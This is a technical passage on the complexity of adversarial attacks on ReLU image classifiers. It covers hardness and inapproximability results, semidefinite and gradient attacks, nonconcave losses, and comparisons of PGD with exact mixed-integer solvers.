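The search through on/off patterns then has to cover only the unstable units. If there are k unstable units, there are 2^k patterns, and each requires solving one linear program. The program's constraints are the limits of the threat set and, for each unstable unit, one inequality that keeps it in its chosen state.

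An exact attack therefore needs at most 2^k linear programs, however many units the network has. For a classifier with several classes, it needs at most that many for each wrong class, with the logit difference as the output. Twenty unstable units mean about a million programs, and sixty mean about 10¹⁸. Interval bounds are a quick way to sort the units into stable and unstable. Loose bounds may label some stable units as unstable, which makes the attack slower but doesn't affect the answer.

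The bound explains how exact methods can work on a network with hundreds of units. It also explains why their running times vary so much, since each additional unstable neuron can double the work. Some training methods are designed to keep k, the number of unstable neurons, small.

### Why no fraction of the maximum is guaranteed

Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that provably get close to the optimum. One is maximizing the cut network over the unit box, where the maximum is the size of a graph's largest cut. If we assign each vertex to one of two groups at random, each edge has a 50% chance of connecting the two groups, so the average cut contains half of all the edges, which is at least half the maximum.

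Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised this factor to 0.878 in 1995. They used a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over vectors that depends only on the vectors' inner products. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. This one assigns each vertex a unit vector so that the vectors of neighbouring vertices are as nearly opposite as possible overall. A random plane through the origin then splits the vectors into two groups. For the cut network, this split gives a perturbation whose output is on average at least 87.8% of the maximum.

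All the output weights of the cut network are positive. Suppose instead that each edge {i, j} has a whole-number weight wᵢⱼ, which may be negative, and let the output be

g(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ [ ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ].

The output is no longer convex, but its maximum is still attained at an input that corresponds to a cut. If we draw a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and put every vertex with an input above t in one group and the rest in the other, we separate i from j with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|. So g(x) is the average weight of the resulting cuts, and at least one of them weighs g(x) or more. The maximum over the unit box is therefore the weight of the heaviest cut, or 0 if no cut has positive weight.

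In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a positive cut exists is NP-complete. This rules out every multiplicative guarantee for efficient attacks, unless P = NP. An attack that always achieved at least one thousandth of the maximum would return a positive output exactly when the maximum is positive, so it would decide whether a positive cut exists. The same is true for any other positive fraction. The 2026 paper adds that approximation within any factor is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, so a small d doesn't make such a guarantee possible.

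The two algorithms for ordinary cuts lose their guarantees when edges can have negative weights. If a triangle's edges have weights 3, −2 and −2, the heaviest cut weighs 1, but a random cut weighs −½ on average. In the semidefinite method, if the vectors at the ends of an edge form an angle of 0.1 radians, the program counts the edge as 0.25% cut, while the random plane cuts it 3.2% of the time. This excess does no harm when the weight is positive. When the weight is negative, the expected loss on that edge is almost 13 times what the program counted, and the ratio grows without limit as the angle shrinks.

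Approximating the highest loss is hard too. If the correct class has a logit of 0 and the wrong class has a logit of 20(g(x) − ½), the highest cross-entropy loss in the box is about 0.000045 when no positive cut exists and at least 10 when one does. An attack that always reached even 1/200,000 of the highest loss, or always came within 9 of it, would therefore reveal whether a positive cut exists.

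A weaker kind of approximation is still possible when the output weights have mixed signs. Let P(x) be the total contribution of the units with positive output weights and N(x) the total that the other units subtract. The problem is to decide whether P ever exceeds N. In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues restate this geometrically for networks without biases. Each group of units defines a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments, and P never exceeds N exactly when P's zonotope lies inside N's. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that distinguishes the case where P's zonotope fits inside N's from the case where it doesn't fit even after N's is enlarged by a factor s = O(√(d/log d)).

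For the signed cut network, this means distinguishing the case where P never exceeds N from the case where P exceeds s times N at some input. With d = 784 inputs, √(d/log d) is about 11. A network in which P exceeds N by only 5% at its worst input fits neither case, although that input is still an adversarial example.

### Approximating the minimum adversarial distance

Finding an adversarial example that is only nearly as close as possible can also be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum adversarial distance in the ℓ1 norm within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this ratio is about 9.

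The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain all n elements. A greedy algorithm chooses at most about ln n times as many sets as necessary, and earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better unless P = NP.

The network has one input for each of the d sets, all 0 at the clean input. Choosing a set means raising its input above 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network computes the maximum input among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the minimum of these maxima. The output is positive only if every element belongs to a chosen set. The smallest ℓ1 change that changes the network's classification is therefore between 1 − 1/d and 1 times the size of the smallest cover. In this argument, n is the number of elements. Computing the maxima and minima takes extra ReLU units, so in terms of neurons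 the ratio is a constant times the logarithm.

A short argument using the signed cut network gives a much stronger result. Suppose we add the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) to the network, subtract 0.001 from the output, and let the classifier switch class when the output is positive. At the clean input, where every xᵢ is 0, the output is −0.001.

- If a positive cut exists, it weighs at least 1. Raising the inputs in one of its groups to just over 0.001 makes the output positive.
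- If none exists, the cut part never rises above 0, so x₁ has to exceed 1.001. Raising every input to just over that value is enough, because the cut part depends only on differences.

The minimum ℓ∞ distance is therefore either at most 0.001 or exactly 1.001, and deciding which is NP-hard. We can make the ratio between the two distances as large as we like by replacing 0.001 with a smaller number. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum adversarial distance of ReLU networks within any fixed factor. The same is true for the other ℓp norms, because they change the smaller distance by at most a factor equal to the number of inputs.

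On small trained networks, though, Weng and colleagues found that the exact distances were only two to three times as large as their own fast certified lower bounds.

### A larger budget for the attacker

Some simpler classifiers allow a guarantee of this kind. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies classifiers that predict the sign of a polynomial. Degree-1 classifiers are linear, and an exact attack on them is easy. A degree-2 polynomial can contain products of two inputs, and finding its maximum over a box is NP-hard.

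Their algorithm takes such a classifier with n inputs and a budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm. With high probability, it either finds an adversarial example within O(√log n) times ε or certifies that none exists within ε. It works as follows:

1. Write the quantity to maximize as a quadratic function of the changes zᵢ, positive when the classifier errs.
2. Replace each zᵢ by a vector uᵢ of length at most ε, and add a unit vector u₀. Products zᵢzⱼ become inner products uᵢ·uⱼ, and single terms zᵢ become uᵢ·u₀.
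3. Solve this semidefinite program. Every allowed perturbation corresponds to some choice of vectors, so the program's optimum is at least the true maximum. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within ε.
4. Otherwise, turn the vectors back into numbers. Each zᵢ becomes uᵢ·u₀ plus the inner product of a random Gaussian vector with the part of uᵢ perpendicular to u₀.
5. Repeat step 4 several times and keep the best result.

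The random step keeps the average of every product zᵢzⱼ equal to uᵢ·uⱼ, so the polynomial's average value equals the program's optimum. A single draw does at least as well as this average with constant probability, but some changes exceed the budget. Each zᵢ has a random part with standard deviation at most ε, and the largest of n such values is typically about √(2 ln n) times ε, or about 3.7ε for 784 inputs.

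An approximate answer can leave the original question open, because an adversarial example at distance 3ε doesn't show whether there is another within ε. Awasthi and colleagues consider a much better budget factor unlikely, because it would improve on the best known algorithm for quadratic programming, which here means maximizing a sum of terms aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ where every xᵢ is 1 or −1. That algorithm gets within a factor O(log n) of the maximum, and the budget factor is the square root of this, O(√(log n)).

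The same limit appears in training. If some degree-2 classifier makes no errors under any attack of size ε, Awasthi and colleagues can learn, in polynomial time, one that has low error under attacks smaller by a factor of O(√log n). They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. If quadratic programming is hard to approximate within a factor η, any polynomial-time learner must lose a factor of order √η in attack size, unless NP = RP (which would mean that fast randomized algorithms solve every problem in NP). Earlier work proves this hardness for η of at least (log n)^c, for some constant c > 0, under the stronger assumption that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms. The upper and lower bounds would match if η were of order log n.

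A learner can avoid a classifier that is hard to check and choose another, so the proof needs more than the hardness of attacking a given classifier. The reduction uses O(n²) training points that force any degree-2 classifier labeling them correctly to be close to one particular polynomial. A second theorem shows that if the learner must handle the full perturbation budget, even getting the error under attack below ¼ is hard, although a classifier with no such errors exists.

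### A semidefinite attack on ReLU networks

Awasthi and colleagues extended the attack to ReLU networks with one hidden layer by writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2. The quantity to maximize then contains terms of the form +|a|, which push the output towards the wrong class, and −|a|, which push it back. Each +|a| equals the maximum of y·a over y between −1 and 1, which produces products of variables, as in the degree-2 case. If all the terms are −|a|, a linear program finds the maximum.

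When both kinds occur together, the paper gives no guarantee that holds for every network, only one that depends on the solution the semidefinite program returns. It leaves open which structural property of a network would suffice. Some such condition is necessary, because no fixed budget factor works for the signed cut network with its extra unit. In every case, a negative optimum still certifies that the network is robust around the given input.

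They tested the semidefinite attack on a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, adversarially trained on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.3. They ran PGD on the test images, then drew random samples from its successes and its failures. The semidefinite attack found adversarial examples for 297 of the 300 sampled successes and 244 of the 800 sampled failures.

Running the network on the altered images confirms the error in all 244 cases, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the method. The network's true accuracy under attack was therefore at most about 70% of the figure PGD gave. It may be lower still, because the semidefinite attack targeted only the class with the second-highest score. However, a PGD attack with more steps or restarts might have found some of the same examples.

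At ε = 0.01, PGD succeeded on 138 test images. The semidefinite attack succeeded on all 138, and also on 45 of the 100 images that looked most vulnerable among PGD's failures, judged by the gap between the two highest class scores.

To keep the final perturbations within ε = 0.3 after the random step, Awasthi and colleagues had to give the semidefinite program a limit of 0.021, about 14 times smaller. Each program also took an average of 200 seconds to solve on a desktop computer. At that rate, a single pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 139 days.

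## Why is the adversarial loss nonconcave, and what can a gradient attack guarantee?

The semidefinite attack found errors that PGD had missed, but it is far too slow for training. Training relies on PGD, which uses only the gradient and can only move in directions that increase the loss, so the loss it reaches depends on the shape of the loss function.

A function is concave if its graph between any two points never falls below the straight line that joins them. A gradient attack can't get stuck on a concave loss, because every local maximum is a global one. If some point z in the threat set has a higher loss than the current point, the loss rises immediately along the straight line towards z, and that line stays inside the threat set because the set is a box.

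ReLU networks break concavity because max(0, z) bends upwards at z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A hidden unit with a negative output weight bends the output downwards, which concavity allows, but one with a positive weight bends it upwards and can create a valley. Cross-entropy adds more upward curvature because it is convex in the input within each linear piece of the network.

Convexity alone does not make the loss hard to maximize. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is also convex, yet a single FGSM step maximizes it because the same direction increases the loss everywhere. PGD fails when it starts on the wrong side of a valley in the loss, as it did on the toy network that computes |x|.

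### A local maximum with four inputs

The cut network of a small graph shows how this happens with several inputs. Take a cycle of four vertices, with edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The output is

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|.

The slope in any one input is the number of neighbours with a lower value minus the number with a higher value.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), where the output is 1.6. The first input is above both its neighbours, so its slope is 2, and the third is below both its neighbours, so its slope is −2. The second and fourth each have one higher and one lower neighbour, so their slopes are 0. PGD raises x₁ to 1, lowers x₃ to 0 and stops at (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2) with an output of 2. The maximum output is 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0).

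The stopping point is a local maximum on a plateau. With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the output is 2 whatever the values of x₂ and x₄, because changing either one lengthens one edge and shortens another by the same amount. PGD could escape without ever decreasing the output by lowering x₂ and x₄ to 0 and then raising x₃. It doesn't find this path because the gradient is zero with respect to x₂ and x₄.

With a uniformly random start, all 24 orderings of the four inputs are equally likely, and the ordering alone determines where PGD ends:

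- In 8 orderings, the two highest inputs are opposite each other in the cycle. Both rise to 1, the other two fall to 0, and the output reaches 4.
- In the other 16, the two highest inputs are neighbours. Only the highest input rises and only the lowest falls, so the output stops at 2.

One third of random starts therefore reach the maximum. PGD does worse if it starts from the clean input, where every coordinate is ½. Every hidden unit is then exactly at its kink, where software usually sets the slope to 0, so PGD never leaves that point, which is the lowest in the box.

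### Do similar losses mean that the attack is optimal?

Restarts are one remedy, and they work well on a single cycle, where 20 random starts all miss the maximum only about 3 times in 10,000. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues studied the loss around several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the box until the loss levelled off.

The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The perturbations, however, were about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles close to 90° between them. On the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image.

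Mądry and colleagues concluded that gradient methods can handle the inner maximization. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients with respect to the input would find much better maxima than PGD. They did not rule out isolated higher maxima, but expected them to be hard to find with gradient methods.

Restarts did matter for some images. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy against 100-step PGD was 2.5 percentage points lower with 20 starts than with one.

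The 4-cycle shows why similar losses across restarts are weak evidence that an attack has found the maximum. Suppose a graph consists of 200 separate 4-cycles. The cut network then has 800 inputs, about as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and its maximum output is 800. Each restart reaches 4 on about a third of the cycles and 2 on the rest. The total averages 533 with a standard deviation of 13, and the best of 100,000 restarts is typically near 590. The maximum is 20 standard deviations above the average, and a restart has about one chance in 10⁹⁵ of reaching it.

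These restarts would look much like those Mądry and colleagues plotted. The final values form a narrow cluster without outliers. The angle between any two perturbations is usually within a few degrees of 90°. Halfway between two of them, the output is about 340, which is lower than at either end but higher than the average of 267 at random points.

Each of the 200 cycles has two optimal corners, so 2²⁰⁰ corners of the box attain the maximum of 800. Restarts miss all of them because the loss each restart reaches is a sum of 200 independent results, one per cycle, and such a sum stays close to its average. The cluster of final losses shows where a typical climb ends, which can be far below the maximum.

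This network is nevertheless trivial to attack, because we can solve each cycle separately by trying its 16 corners, which takes 3,200 small calculations in total. Gradient ascent can therefore fail on an easy problem, and its losses can cluster even when the attack isn't optimal.

Mądry and colleagues compared their restriction to gradient attacks with a standard assumption in cryptography, that attackers can use any polynomial-time method. Gradient attacks are a much narrower class. An attacker who knows the weights of the 200-cycle network can see which inputs are connected and find the worst perturbation in polynomial time, even if every restart of PGD fails. Experiments that compute the true optimum can test whether trained networks also have much higher maxima that gradient attacks miss.

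### Reaching and recognizing a local maximum

A weaker guarantee would be that PGD reaches a local maximum quickly. This roughly holds for a smooth function, whose gradient changes gradually, because gradient steps reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most s within a number of steps proportional to 1/s². Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, contrast this with piecewise linear functions, for which no such bound exists.

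Under mild conditions, repeated gradient steps on a piecewise linear function eventually approach stationary points, where the surrounding slopes give no first-order reason to move. But no fixed number of steps is enough for all such functions. For any number of steps, step sizes and starting point, there is a piecewise linear function of two variables on which all of those steps stay away from even nearly stationary points. This is true even if the function's slope must be at most 6 everywhere.

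Checking whether a given point is a local maximum can also be hard when many hidden units are at their kinks at once. If no unit is at its kink, the output is linear near the point, and one gradient gives the answer.

For example, the cut network with positive and negative edge weights outputs 0 at the clean input. Shrinking the box shrinks all outputs in proportion, so a positive output anywhere in the box implies positive outputs arbitrarily close to the clean input. The clean input is therefore a local maximum exactly when no cut has positive weight, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Tian and So prove a general hardness theorem of this kind for piecewise linear functions, which holds even when all the numbers involved are small. They also show that testing for approximate stationarity is hard.

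*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) shows that direct enumeration can test whether a point is stationary in time s^(O(d)) for functions written in a suitable form, where d is the number of inputs and s is the length of the description. This is polynomial in s when d is fixed, but the problem is W[1]-hard in d, so there is probably no algorithm whose exponent on s stays the same as d grows.

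Ye also shows that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, assuming that no algorithm finds cliques of size k with an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis doesn't disprove the assumption. In 2026 Vassilevska Williams and Zamir found a faster clique algorithm, but its exponent is still proportional to k. Because Froese and colleagues' reduction also starts from cliques, the same assumption would restore their bound for finding the maximum output, which rules out an exponent of √d.

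### Measuring how far a climb has got

In practice, an engineer can ask how much higher the gradient suggests PGD could still go. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of this. It is the largest increase in loss that any move within the box would produce if the current gradient stayed the same everywhere. For the ℓ∞ box it has a simple formula,

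c(δ) = ε‖∇L‖₁ − δ·∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x + δ. The measure is zero if the gradient is zero or if every pixel with a non-zero gradient is already at the end of its range that the gradient points to.

If the loss is concave, the highest loss in the box is at most c(δ) above the current one, so a value of zero proves that the attack is optimal. Without concavity, c(δ) can be zero at a point that is not optimal, as the 4-cycle shows. With the network's output as the loss and ε = ½, the gradient at the starting point (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) is (2, 0, −2, 0), and c(δ) is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. PGD then gains exactly that much. At the point where it stops, c(δ) is 0, although the output is only half the maximum. c(δ) is also 0 at the clean input, where the output is lowest, if the software sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to 0.

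The measure can still show that an attack stopped too early. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD steps and sorted the resulting images by their value of c. Images with lower values had a higher average loss, and the network classified fewer of them correctly. In standard adversarial training, fewer than 30% of the perturbations late in training had a value below 0.1. So for most training examples at that stage, the gradient still indicated that the loss could rise by at least 0.1 when PGD stopped.

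Wang and colleagues also proved that adversarial training converges if the measure is small enough at each step. Their theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the box around every training example, meaning it curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction. A ReLU network with cross-entropy loss can't satisfy this, because its loss is convex within each linear piece. The assumption also rules out the false maxima that make the inner maximization difficult.

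### Linear networks with squared loss

Proofs exist that PGD succeeds on some restricted networks. The simplest case is a linear network w·x with the squared loss ½(w·x − y)². Unlike the logistic loss, this loss grows as the output moves away from y in either direction, so it can have two local maxima even for a linear network.

Let r = w·x − y be the error at the clean input. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the attacker can shift the output by up to ε‖w‖₂ in either direction. Increasing the existing error leads to the higher maximum, ½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)². Shifting the output in the other direction moves it past the correct value, where the loss reaches at most ½(ε‖w‖₂ − |r|)².

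*Understanding the Convergence of Adversarial Training for Overparameterized Linear Neural Networks* (Thaker, 2019) proved that gradient ascent from the centre of the ball always reaches the global maximum. At the centre, the gradient points in the direction that increases the existing error, and this direction leads to the global maximum. A random start may lie on the other side of the hyperplane on which the output is exactly right, and gradient ascent then ends at the lower maximum.

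Random starts also usually succeed at the beginning of training. Thaker showed that, for random weights and suitably distributed data, they reach the global maximum with probability at least 95%. But as training reduces the error r, the hyperplane moves closer to the centre of the ball and more random starts land on the wrong side. These failed starts also fall short of the global maximum by less, because the two maxima differ by 2|r|ε‖w‖₂, which shrinks to zero with r.

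The best starting point depends on the network. The centre is ideal for a linear network with squared loss but useless for the cut network.

### Leaky ReLUs and a reflected loss

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) compares PGD with the best possible attack on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which compute max(αz, z). This function is an ordinary ReLU when α = 0 and linear when α = 1.

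They first changed the loss that the attack maximizes. For two classes and a margin z, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is almost flat when the network is confidently right. At z = 20, its slope is about −2 billionths. They replaced it with the reflected loss −ln(1 + e^z), whose slope at z = 20 is almost −1. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so the same perturbation maximizes both, but the reflected loss gives the attack a usable gradient from the start.

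The choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's success. Mianjy and Arora trained an ordinary ReLU network, without adversarial examples, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Under an ℓ2 PGD attack of radius 2, the network's error rate was 0.3% when the attack used cross-entropy and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. FGSM was equally successful with both losses because it uses only the signs of the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists masked gradients and poorly conditioned optimization among the reasons a network can appear robust when it isn't.

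The theorem applies to an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The network has m hidden units, output weights of κ or −κ, and a matrix W of hidden weights whose squares sum to ‖W‖². Suppose that some perturbation in the ball pushes the margin down to

−2ε(1 − α)κ√m‖W‖

or lower. Then PGD on the reflected loss, with a small enough step size, finds a perturbation that gives the wrong class at least half the probability it has under the best perturbation, minus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

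This guarantee is global because it compares PGD with the best attack in the whole ball. But half a probability is at most ½, so the theorem as stated doesn't ensure that PGD changes the network's answer. A stronger inequality in the proof does ensure this if the lowest margin in the ball is below about −1.8 and PGD runs for enough steps.

The required margin is a more serious limitation. Within the ball, the margin can change by at most εκ√m‖W‖. If the network classifies the clean input correctly, the margin starts above zero, so it can fall far enough only if 2(1 − α) < 1. The theorem therefore applies to correctly classified inputs only when α > ½, which makes each unit closer to linear than to an ordinary ReLU. Smaller output weights don't help, because they reduce the possible change in the margin by the same factor.

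The proof also covers only two classes. With more classes, the attacker has to choose which wrong class to aim for, and Mianjy and Arora show that the natural choice, the runner-up, can fail. Suppose three classes have the scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the input is (1, 0). The second class is the runner-up, but no perturbation of size 0.3 gives it the highest score. Raising x₂ to 0.3 does give the third class a score of 3, which beats the first class's 2.

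### A local guarantee for random weights

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD finds a local maximum on a network with random weights, like one at the start of training. The network has one hidden layer of softplus units, which compute ln(1 + e^z), a smooth approximation of the ReLU. The result holds for the squared loss when the network's error is nonzero everywhere in the threat set, an ℓ2 ball.

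The proof first shows that inside the ball, the gradient is large enough for every step to make progress, so PGD reaches the surface. It then shows that the surface has no saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead uphill. With high probability, PGD with step size η comes within order √η of a local maximum after about 1/η² steps.

The conditions are demanding. The number of hidden units, m, must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, that is about 17 million units, ignoring a constant factor. The radius must be below order 1/(log m)², and the step size must be small.

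A gradient attack can guarantee only a local maximum of the loss. Deng and colleagues argue that this is good enough, citing Mądry and colleagues' observation that local maxima tend to have similar losses. But restarts on the 200-cycle network also end at similar values, and those are about a third below the maximum, so similar losses don't show that a local maximum is good enough. Separate proofs cover single gradient steps on random networks.

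### Adding a penalty to make the problem concave

Sinha and colleagues took a different approach and changed the inner maximization so that gradient ascent can solve it. In place of a fixed limit on the perturbation, the attacker pays a penalty that grows with its squared length. For a clean input z₀, the attacker maximizes

h(z) = ℓ(z) − (γ/2)‖z − z₀‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, γ sets the strength of the penalty and the norm is the Euclidean one.

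The method requires the gradient of ℓ to be L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most Lt. The loss then can't curve upwards faster than this:

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z)·(z′ − z) + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Expanding the penalty around z in the same way gives a quadratic term of exactly (γ/2)‖z′ − z‖². Subtracting it leaves

h(z′) ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z)·(z′ − z) − ((γ − L)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

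If γ > L, the last term is negative and h is strongly concave. If ∇h is zero at some point, the inequality implies that h is lower everywhere else, so that point is the unique global maximum.

Gradient ascent also finds this maximum quickly. With step size 1/γ, each step replaces z with z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ. Because the gradient is L-Lipschitz, each step divides the distance to the maximum by at least γ/L. If γ = 2L, twenty steps reduce the distance at least a millionfold.

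When gradient ascent finds the maximizer z\* of h, it also finds the worst perturbation in an ordinary threat set, the ℓ2 ball around z₀ whose radius is the distance from z₀ to z\*. Any other point in this ball has no larger penalty than z\* and no higher value of h, so its loss can't be higher either. For a ball of any other radius ρ, the highest loss is at most h(z\*) + (γ/2)ρ², which is a certified bound.

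However, the user can't choose R. At the maximum, R equals ‖∇ℓ(z\*)‖/γ, so the condition γ > L keeps it below ‖∇ℓ(z\*)‖/L. If the loss curves sharply, L is large and the guarantee covers only small perturbations. R also varies between training examples, because the penalty for a given γ limits the average squared perturbation over the dataset rather than each one separately.

ReLU networks don't qualify, because their gradients jump at each kink and no finite L exists. Increasing γ doesn't fix this. For example, if the loss is |x|, the penalized loss has two local maxima whenever the clean input is closer to zero than 1/γ. Sinha and colleagues therefore used ELUs, which are smooth alternatives to ReLUs. Smoothing doesn't get around the hardness proofs, though, because rounding off the cut network's kinks while keeping it close to the original makes L very large and the guaranteed radius very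 small.

The method doesn't extend to the usual ℓ∞ threat set either. The squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so subtracting it doesn't add downward curvature in every direction. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for that case.

They tested the ℓ2 version on MNIST with 15 gradient steps per example. In their main experiment, the penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to train against larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. They acknowledge that with large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

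## How close do attacks come to the true optimum where it has been computed?

No theorem limits how far a gradient attack can fall below the true maximum on an ordinary trained network. On small networks, we can measure the shortfall by running an attack and an exact solver on the same images. On average, a good set of attacks finds an adversarial example only a few percent farther away than the true nearest one. But at a fixed radius, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 11% to 43% of the vulnerable images on five networks for which the exact answer is known.

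### How an exact solver handles a ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the attacker's problem as a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the unstable neurons need such variables. If such a neuron computes y = max(0, z), with z between l < 0 and u > 0, the solver adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

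y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The solver rarely has to try every combination of zeros and ones. It first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. With l = −1, u = 3 and z = 1, for example, the relaxed constraints allow y to reach 1.5, although the ReLU outputs 1. The solver then picks one neuron, fixes its a at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and solves both smaller programs. It discards any branch whose upper bound is no better than the value of the best perturbation found so far. When no branches remain, that perturbation is optimal. If time runs out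 first, the optimum lies between that perturbation's value and the highest remaining bound.

The reliability of a claim that no adversarial example exists depends on the solver's code and how it handles rounding errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which a valid counterexample from one solver overrules every solver that claimed that none exists. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The organizers penalized one of its answers as incorrect or unsupported, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. If no solver finds a counterexample, a false claim of robustness can go unnoticed.

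### Ninety attacks on a small digit classifier

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared Carlini and Wagner's attack with the exact minimum on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. The attack uses gradients to minimize the distance from the clean image plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. They ran it on ten test images, targeting each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 cases. They then used the Reluplex solver and binary search to find the minimum distance to within 0.001, and repeated everything on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

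In the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In those cases, the distances it found were on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's on both networks. On the ordinary network, the average distance fell from 0.042 to 0.038. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks are about as strong as training needs.

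Some individual misses were much larger, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver's examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's. The attack's first steps had led away from the nearest example and towards a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the known answer corrected this, but random initial steps didn't help much, so restarts may not have fixed these cases.

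The attack measured the benefit of adversarial training more accurately than it measured any one distance. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Because the solver's distances are minima, the improvement holds against every possible attack on those images, but the evidence comes from only ten images and one small network.

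### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Adversarial training uses a fixed radius ε, so a more relevant test compares how many images PGD can attack within ε with how many an exact solver can. Tjeng and colleagues did this for the whole MNIST test set. For the five networks below, their solver determined for every image whether an attack exists. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

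| Training method | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The four networks with certified training share one architecture, so the rise from 11% to 43% isn't due to size. But each was trained for its own ε, so both the radius and the weights differ from one network to the next.

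Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images on these four networks by minimum adversarial distance to see which ones PGD misses. With one random start per image, PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. At the same distance, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger perturbations.

Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only from starting points where the climb leads to an adversarial example. There may be few of these if the nearest adversarial example is just inside the boundary of the box, and more if it is well inside, because adversarial inputs then probably fill more of the box. More restarts would presumably recover some of the missed examples, so the table reports results for a weak version of PGD. That version is still relevant to training, which typically uses one start per training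 example.

The solver's running time also depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number. One network with certified training had 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable for a typical image at ε = 0.1. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had about 546 unstable ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. PGD found an error of 4.10% on this second network, but because of the timeouts, the exact error is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. Excluding the 0.96% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack, PGD missed between 3% and 50% of the vulnerable images. Exact results therefore come disproportionately from networks whose training made them easy to verify.

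Size alone was less of an obstacle to the solver. It ran out of time on only 0.31% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,900 of them unstable. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images on this network. However, the network misclassified 73% of images even before any attack.

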